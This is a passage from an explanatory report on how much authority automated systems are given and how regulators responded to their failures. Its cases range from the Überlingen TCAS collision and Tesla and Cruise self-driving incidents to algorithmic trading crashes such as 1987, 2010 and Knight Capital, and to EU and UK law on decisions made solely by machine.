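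The Swiss controller responsible for the area noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's TCAS gave an instruction to climb. One of the crew pointed this out, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The DHL crew also descended, following the instruction from their own TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS gave an instruction to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 deaths on the airliner and two on the cargo aircraft.

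The controller's instruction could have worked if the DHL aircraft had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions could have worked if both crews had followed them. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. An override that disrupts a coordinated plan can be dangerous even if the person giving the alternative instruction is competent.

The Tupolev crew had not clearly broken international rules. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that American regulations already told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, did not cover conflicts between the two. German investigators found the international and national rules "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", according to Aviation Safety Network.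 They also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

According to FlightGlobal, the investigators saw TCAS as a last line of defence and believed that a crew's only correct response to its instructions was to follow them. In 2003 ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when the other aircraft does the opposite of what it should, and Airbus developed an autopilot mode that follows TCAS instructions without the pilot's help.

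As with the 737 MAX, there had been an earlier warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. Albright puts the distance between them at 35 feet. International rules changed only after 71 people had died in Germany.

The different outcomes make sense if regulators ask whether the human or the software was right. The 737 MAX pilots were right to resist software that was wrong, while the Tupolev crew over Überlingen rejected a correct TCAS instruction. The 737 pilots also had something to add, because they could see that they were not about to stall. Over Überlingen, neither the controller nor the Tupolev crew knew in time what the other aircraft's TCAS had instructed its pilots to do.

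Neither accident led regulators to remove the automation. An accident can increase a machine's authority, as Überlingen did, or reduce it, so forecasters can't assume a reduction. Two contrasting accidents can't show which outcome is more common.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Airliners once carried navigators, radio operators and flight engineers as well as two pilots. Automation gradually replaced all but the pilots, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets. Aircraft makers and airlines have since looked at whether one pilot would be enough.

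The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two ways of flying with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would be aboard, but one could rest while the other flew alone during the cruise. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would operate the whole flight alone. Both would need to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

EASA concluded in 2025 that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that letting one pilot fly the cruise in current cockpits was as safe as the present arrangement. The lone pilot might fall ill, become drowsy or need the toilet, and would have nobody to check for mistakes. A colleague woken in an emergency might at first be too groggy to help, which is called sleep inertia. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the risks for the agency.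 According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the conclusion was not a surprise, since EASA had said in January that cockpits would have to change first.

Most objections to flying airliners with a single pilot are about people. An Airbus A350 has already taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands just above the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. This shows what the aircraft can do when nothing fails, but the second pilot is there mainly for the rare flight when something does. Air France 447 complicates the case for a second pilot, because two pilots in the cockpit still failed to understand what was happening.

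EASA left the idea open. It wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and detects when a pilot is unwell or inattentive, and to test it first with two pilots aboard. The technology would have to be shown to help in ordinary flights before it could replace a pilot. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in keeping their jobs, welcomed the result as a halt to the plans for now.

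### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Drivers get far less training than pilots for a similar monitoring job. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road, keep hands on the wheel and intervene when necessary. Drivers on a busy road can also have only a second or two to intervene, while pilots at cruising altitude usually have longer.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents in which Teslas using it encountered stationary emergency vehicles. In one part of its analysis, NHTSA examined 109 crashes for which it could estimate when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which was enough time to brake, and in 19 of those it was visible for more than ten. The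 figures come only from crashes, so they don't show how often drivers intervened successfully, but they are strong evidence that many of the drivers who crashed were not watching.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), submitted to NHTSA, covers 2,031,220 cars. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but agreed to a recall to end the investigation. It sent the cars a free software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose the use of automatic steering.

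The recall mostly tried to make drivers better supervisors and did little to restrict what Autopilot could do with an attentive driver. By Bainbridge's argument, improving supervision is probably the harder task. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, citing 20 later crashes. It also noted in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

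Tesla's driver-assistance systems were in use in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to Lambert's *Tesla's record month* (2026). A monthly count also depends on how many cars used the systems and how far they drove, so the record does not show that the systems became more dangerous.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis do not rely on a human driver to stay attentive. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

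California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In the suspension order, the department accused Cruise of failing to disclose the car's attempt to pull over. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). In 2024 the company admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash, which makes its reply less convincing.

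After an earlier collision with a fire engine, the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reports. The October suspension returned the cars to human supervision, since Cruise could still test them with a safety driver. Cruise stopped its taxis across the country. The suspension could have been temporary, but it became permanent after General Motors ended its funding for the service in December 2024.

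Cruise's rivals kept their permits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had opened to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In August, California's utilities commission had approved its expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. That October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

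Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo reported 201 collisions there between July and September, or 6.0 per million miles. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures, which count even minor contact as collisions.

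Growth has been uneven. Waymo itself kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, but left their authority on other roads unchanged. Its remote staff also assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles. They can cover far more cars than drivers could, but the cars still have some human supervision.

Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's driverless taxis have covered more than 10 million miles, compared with over 200 million for Waymo's. Tesla has not made clear whether its total includes supervised driving. The authority given to its taxis can vary by state. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that those in the Bay Area still have human supervisors because of California's rules, while Texas and Florida have fewer obstacles.

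On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that has no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over the driving. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It is examining how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and how far Tesla relied on treating some of them as inapplicable to a car without manual controls.

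## Automated trading and decisions too fast for people

In automated trading, software decides when to buy or sell shares and other investments, and sends the orders. The supervisor of a trading program often has even less time to step in than a pilot does. If a share is briefly a cent cheaper on one exchange than on another, the first computer to trade on the difference makes the profit, so a firm whose rivals trade by machine can't have a person approve each order.

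On the scale of authority, such programs either act and report or act alone. People still control them, but mostly in advance, by choosing the rule and limiting how much the program may buy or lose. These limits work only if somebody thought of the right ones.

### Portfolio insurance

In the 1980s many American pension funds adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to let them profit from rising share prices without losing too much when prices fell. Software calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each price level, and the fund had to sell shares as prices fell.

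Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. Under a simple version of the rule, the fund holds shares worth four times its cushion, which is the amount it has above that minimum. The cushion is $20 million, so the fund starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $72 million and the fund is worth $92 million, which leaves a cushion of $12 million. The rule now allows only $48 million in shares, so the fund must sell $24 million worth.

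The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, found that a typical portfolio insurance model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%. Most funds using these models sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, rather than the shares themselves, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade.

The strategy can work for one fund, whose sales hardly affect the market. By October 1987, however, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares were using it. At the lower figure, a 10% fall would require about $12 billion of sales, or $1.2 billion for each 1%. If selling $1.2 billion pushes prices down by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 5% leads to a further 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on until the total reaches 10%. In general,

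total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − g),

where g is the further fall, in percentage points, that follows from each 1% fall. If g reaches 1, prices keep falling until other investors decide that shares are cheap enough to buy. Nobody knew what g was in 1987, because it depended on how many of those investors were waiting.

In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former task force staff member blames the firm that marketed the strategy, and its imitators, for selling it to too many investors.

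### The crash of October 1987

On Wednesday, October 14, disappointing trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers pushed American share prices down. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of shares that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. According to their models, they should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict the insurers' sales and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

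On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and nearly $2 billion of shares. Their selling in the Chicago futures market spread to New York through index arbitrage, in which traders buy futures and sell the underlying shares when the futures are cheaper.

On Tuesday the New York Stock Exchange barred brokers from using its automated order system for index arbitrage on their own account. This removed some of the traders who would normally have bought cheap futures, and futures prices fell 27% in just over two hours. The Chicago exchange then halted futures trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 of those points in the half hour after futures trading resumed. A halt in one market could therefore help or harm the other.

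The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that a few institutions had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", the belief that there would always be enough buyers. But the insurers' $6 billion of sales on Monday was only about 15% of the $41 billion traded in shares and futures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates American futures markets, doubted that selling by insurers and arbitrageurs had produced a downward spiral. It argued that this selling explained at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, and that the adjustment resulted from a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth. In *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), the GAO, Congress's audit office, blamed a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

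London shares were also down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, though some American funds were selling there. The portfolio insurers probably made the crash faster and deeper, because they sold regardless of price and other traders expected more sales. The evidence that they caused most of the crash is weaker.

### Limits on program trading

The New York Stock Exchange responded by restricting program trading, the use of computers to buy or sell a whole basket of shares at once. Its Rule 80A had two main parts. The "sidecar" held program trades in a separate file for five minutes if the main index future fell by 12 points, according to a 1999 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The "collar" limited index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points from its previous close.

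The collar followed another market plunge, on October 13, 1989. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* reports that public anger led the exchange to propose that arbitrage trades be "stabilizing" on volatile days, and that most of the comment letters opposed it. In a falling market, "stabilizing" meant that an arbitrage trader could sell a share only if its price had just risen.

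Fifty points was about 2% of the Dow in 1990 but only about 0.5% in early 1999, so the collar had begun to apply on fairly ordinary days. In February 1999 the exchange abolished the sidecar and changed the collar's threshold to 2%, according to CBOE's *NYSE Rule 80A* (2007). It abolished the collar too in late 2007, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2007). Finextra's *Nyse drops curbs on program trading* reports that the collar had come into force 17 times that year and that the exchange said it had no effect on volatility. The collar also covered only some arbitrage trades on one exchange, while other strategies had multiplied. The exchange had a commercial interest in dropping a rule that restricted its own customers, but the rule seems to have been achieving little by then.

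Circuit breakers lasted longer. They stop all trading, by people and programs alike, when prices move too far. Brady's task force recommended them partly because markets stop anyway when they are overloaded. In 1987 order systems jammed, phone lines were blocked and some dealers stopped responding. A planned halt would give firms time to check who could pay their debts and give buyers time to find bargains.

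American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 and have revised them several times. Under the rules introduced in 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% fall halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The halts gave investors time to think, but on three of those days the index still finished more than 7% down.

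### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes, without triggering any of the market-wide circuit breakers. SEC and CFTC staff investigated together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day. Offers to buy the E-Mini, the most heavily traded future on the S&P 500, had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund group then decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

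| Time (afternoon, New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund group's program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, are among the early buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The E-Mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but end up with only about 200 more. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
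| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-Mini soon begins to recover. |
| From about 2:45 | Many firms' trading systems stop automatically, and some individual shares lose almost all their buyers. |
| About 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes selling, while prices are rising. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back to normal prices. |

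The program sold more when trading was heavy, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more sales. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell about 900. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves and raised the volume to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared. The same fund group had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on May 6.

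The five-second pause seems to have worked. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited it with giving traders time to enter and change their orders. The company was praising its own system, but the regulators' timeline also shows the price stabilising as soon as trading resumed.

Pauses by individual firms had the opposite effect. Their systems stopped because prices had moved so fast, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel their trades, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only a few shares. With so many firms absent, orders to sell at any price met "stub quotes", token offers that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

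The New York exchange also slowed trading in certain shares. CME Group found that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had turned upwards, as orders for them went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. A pause seems to help when everyone stops together, but if only some participants stop, the rest have fewer people to trade with.

After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Other trades stood, so anyone who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss.

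### Disputes over the cause

Newspapers identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, though the regulators did not name it. The Chicago exchange's owner objected to the focus on the firm's order, which made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Those percentages are a poor measure of the order's effect because volume includes contracts that high-frequency traders passed back and forth.

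Net sales are more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, more than the 30,000 gap between the two groups. Without it, buying and selling might have roughly balanced, although a slower fall could also have attracted fewer buyers.

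In 2015 American authorities accused a second trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash from his parents' house in west London. He used a program to place large orders to sell E-Minis and cancel them before anyone could accept, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The futures regulator alleged that his orders had at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell on May 6. But he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. He may have weakened the market further, but it is hard to argue that he caused the crash by himself.

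The official findings came out on September 30, nearly five months after the half hour of trading they explained, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Regulators agreed on a new limit before then, without knowing whose program was to blame. On May 20 the head of the SEC described plans to pause trading in a share if its price moved too far, and the first such pauses won approval on June 10. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 changed by 10% within five minutes, every American market would stop trading it for five minutes.

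### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a mistake in installing software.

Knight was preparing its order system for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician put the new code on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code started the service with a switch that had once started Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The eighth server still had the old code, so the switch started Power Peg there.

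Power Peg was designed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 trades a second, and lost about $10 million a minute.

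Staff had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, starting at about 8:01 that morning. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

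Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. Its positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once. Knight's monitoring tool relied on employees to notice a problem and did not show them the limits.

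Knight had a smaller warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule on market access, and to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. It merged with another electronic trading firm in 2013. Knight's programs kept their authority to trade, but under closer controls.

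### Controls set in advance

The rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those that would exceed a financial limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply.

Other controls work at the exchange or after an order has left the firm.

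| Control | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | The broker's system rejects an order that breaks a set limit. | Many small orders that each look normal, unless the system also adds them up |
| Price band | The exchange blocks trades too far from a share's recent average price. | A steady fall, because the band moves down with the price |
| Circuit breaker | Exchanges stop trading in one share or the whole market. | Damage done before the price reaches the threshold |
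| Cancel-all function | The firm withdraws every order that has not yet led to a trade. | Trades already made, and faults nobody has noticed |

In the United States, price bands began replacing the 2010 single-share pauses in 2013. For most large companies' shares, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the past five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. A cancel-all function could have limited Knight's loss, but only if someone had been willing to use it before finding the cause.

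On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's firm limits blocked $255 billion of it, but its other limits were only warnings, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program that sold the shares in portions. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank almost £62 million in 2024 and found that the trader had been able to dismiss a list of warnings without reading all of them.

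Recent rules still allow automated trading but set conditions on it. In February 2025, India's market regulator set terms for small investors to trade by algorithm through their brokers. Each automated order must carry an identifier so that an exchange can shut off one program without stopping the others. In the United States, the SEC withdrew a proposal in June 2025 that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in AI and other software that guides investors' choices. Rule 15c3-5 remains in place and applies to an order whether a person, a fixed formula or an AI system produced it.

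### Why regulators restricted trading programs and did not ban them

After each of these failures, regulators and exchanges limited what programs could do but let them keep trading. This is partly due to competition, since firms and exchanges accept a restriction more easily if it also covers their rivals. The rules that lasted, such as circuit breakers and pre-trade checks, apply across the market. The New York exchange dropped the collar, which applied only to one kind of trade on its own market.

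Regulators also thought automated trading was useful. In its order against Knight, the SEC credited it with faster trading and some lower costs. But these benefits are less reliable in a crisis. At the worst moment on May 6, 2010, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Most days are ordinary, though, and a ban would give up the benefits on those days too.

The ability to cancel trades is a weaker explanation. It greatly reduced losses in the 2010 crash for people who had sold shares for a penny, but it did little for Knight, and regulators treated trading programs much the same way after both events. The possibility of cancellation also made trading riskier, and some firms withdrew in 2010 partly because they did not know which trades would stand.

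The power to stop all trading probably matters more. Exchanges can halt a market for five seconds or a whole day while people work out what the software is doing, which is impossible with an aircraft in flight. The halt gives people time to make decisions they couldn't make while trading continued, so leaving individual orders to machines is less risky. A halt works only if it covers all the connected markets, which it did not in 1987.

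Portfolio insurance is the main exception to the pattern of restriction. No regulator banned it, but it lost most of its business after the 1987 crash because it had failed to protect clients as promised. Since investors can abandon a strategy without a hearing, a new rule or an announcement, firms may well switch off trading programs for good much more often than the public record suggests.

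## Legal limits on decisions made solely by machine

European law has a general rule that keeps software from making important decisions about people on its own, however well the software works. The rule goes back to a French law of 1978, which parliament passed before an automated decision had caused a scandal. In contrast, regulators restricted MCAS after two crashes, and Australia gave up income averaging after people sued.

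### From the French law to the GDPR

In March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link official files on French citizens through a single identification number. The public outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then, in January 1978, to a data protection law. The law barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated personality profile. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People also gained the right to learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

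A 1995 European directive extended the idea to every member state, without the special rule for courts. It covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated something about a person, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. While drafting it, the European Commission had warned that officials might trust a computer's result too much because it looked objective. The final rule did little about that danger because it didn't apply if a person had a part in the decision. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave wrote in 2017 that authorities had rarely enforced the rule and that organisations could easily get around it.

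Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced it in May 2018. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) divides the rule into three conditions that must all hold for it to apply.

1. There is a decision about an individual.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

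An automatic refusal of an online loan application is a significant decision made solely by machine, while a film recommendation is normally not significant enough to be restricted. An organisation may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. American credit law, by comparison, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but lets a program make the decision.

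Whether these limits apply depends largely on what counts as a decision made "solely" by machine. European regulators advised in 2018 that a token human review does not exempt a decision and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had taken part in removing drivers accused of fraud. An appeal court disagreed two years later because it considered the staff's role little more than symbolic.

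### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells credit scores to lenders but makes no loans itself. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. According to Verfassungsblog, SCHUFA told her the score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a business secret.

Under a literal reading of Article 22, the loan applicant might have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA had only calculated her score, and the lender that refused the loan could not explain a score it had bought. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had favoured a similar reading in 2014, when it ruled that a score was merely input to a decision if a person still had to make the final one.

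The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 7, 2023, its first interpretation of Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and they were concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. They also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it.

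In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan but the score had real authority, and the SCHUFA judgment attached the legal duties to real authority. Calling a score advice is therefore no longer enough to keep it outside the rule. In 2020, the Hague court had left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment would have made it easier to argue that it was, if officials had nearly always acted on the reports.

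The judgment is difficult to apply because whether a score counts as a decision can depend on who buys it. Suppose Bank A refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its cutoff, while Bank B, whose officers also look at savings and employment, refuses 55. SCHUFA is probably making a decision when it sends a score to Bank A but not when it sends one to Bank B. A Verfassungsblog article points out that a bureau has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how a customer will use the score. The article suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision.

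Bank A's high refusal rate, like a low override rate, might only mean that its officers checked the files and agreed with the score. The court set no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but seldom decisive on its own. The judgment gives lenders and bureaus a reason to describe scores that way, whether or not the description is accurate.

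### Explanations and enforcement

On February 27, 2025, the court ruled in a second case, C-203/22, on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had actually used her data to reach its result.

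The company could satisfy this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against hers. SCHUFA's answer to the woman in the earlier case would therefore no longer end the matter.

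Later in 2025 Austria's data protection authority applied the SCHUFA judgment to KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau. A customer had applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the contract and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. It barred KSV1870 from scoring this customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent.

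The authority treated the supplier more leniently, although it was the supplier that had turned the customer away. It accepted that automatic screening was necessary for the supplier's contract and reprimanded the supplier only for telling the customer too little. KSV1870 could not use the same exception because it had no contract with the customer. The order therefore restricted the bureau from supplying a score for this purpose but left the supplier free to automate its refusals. Because the order applied to one person's data, it did not by itself stop KSV1870 from scoring everyone else.

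The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 that September for failing to explain automated rejections of credit card applications. Datenschutz notizen reports that the company had answered applicants with standard text. The size of the fine gives other lenders a reason to explain rejections properly but does not discourage them from using scores.

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points and has 12 criteria, including past payment problems and how long a person has lived at their current address. Consumers can see how many points they get for each criterion. In this respect the score resembles the paper scorecards that American lenders used around 1960. The change makes the score easier to check and dispute, but lenders can rely on it as heavily as before.

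### The rule loosens

Lawmakers were looking for ways to relax the European rule while the courts were making it stricter. France had already relaxed it in 2018 by allowing government agencies to automate more decisions if they could explain them. Its Constitutional Council added that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the agency's control.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on February 5, 2026 it replaced the rule with a new one from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as they provide safeguards. The new rule covers decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify in regulations what that phrase covers.

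The European Commission proposed a smaller change on November 19, 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's wording, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, keeps the same three exceptions, although AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the change as a move away from a general ban. The main practical difference is in the meaning of "necessary" for a contract. The table compares the rules for an online lender whose program refuses a loan without human involvement.

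| | GDPR Article 22 | Commission's proposal | British law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed only under the same exceptions | Allowed, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records |
| The lender's staff could have decided instead | It is harder for the lender to argue that automation was necessary for the contract | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
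| What the applicant can do afterwards | Ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the refusal | The same | The same |

British applicants keep most of their individual rights, but they must do more to exercise them. If a company can automate a decision first and offer a review later, the program's decision stands for anyone who does not object. Few people appealed against Robodebt or MiDAS, so a right to contest decisions may protect far fewer people than a rule that applies to everyone.

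The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the Commission's proposed change to Article 22 in a draft of February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. Part of the idea seems to have returned by May in the Council's revised draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). One of its recitals, which are explanatory passages that guide courts but do not create rules, would let a company automate a contract decision even if a human could make it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was trimming the law and adding to the recitals, which would give regulators more power to interpret the law.

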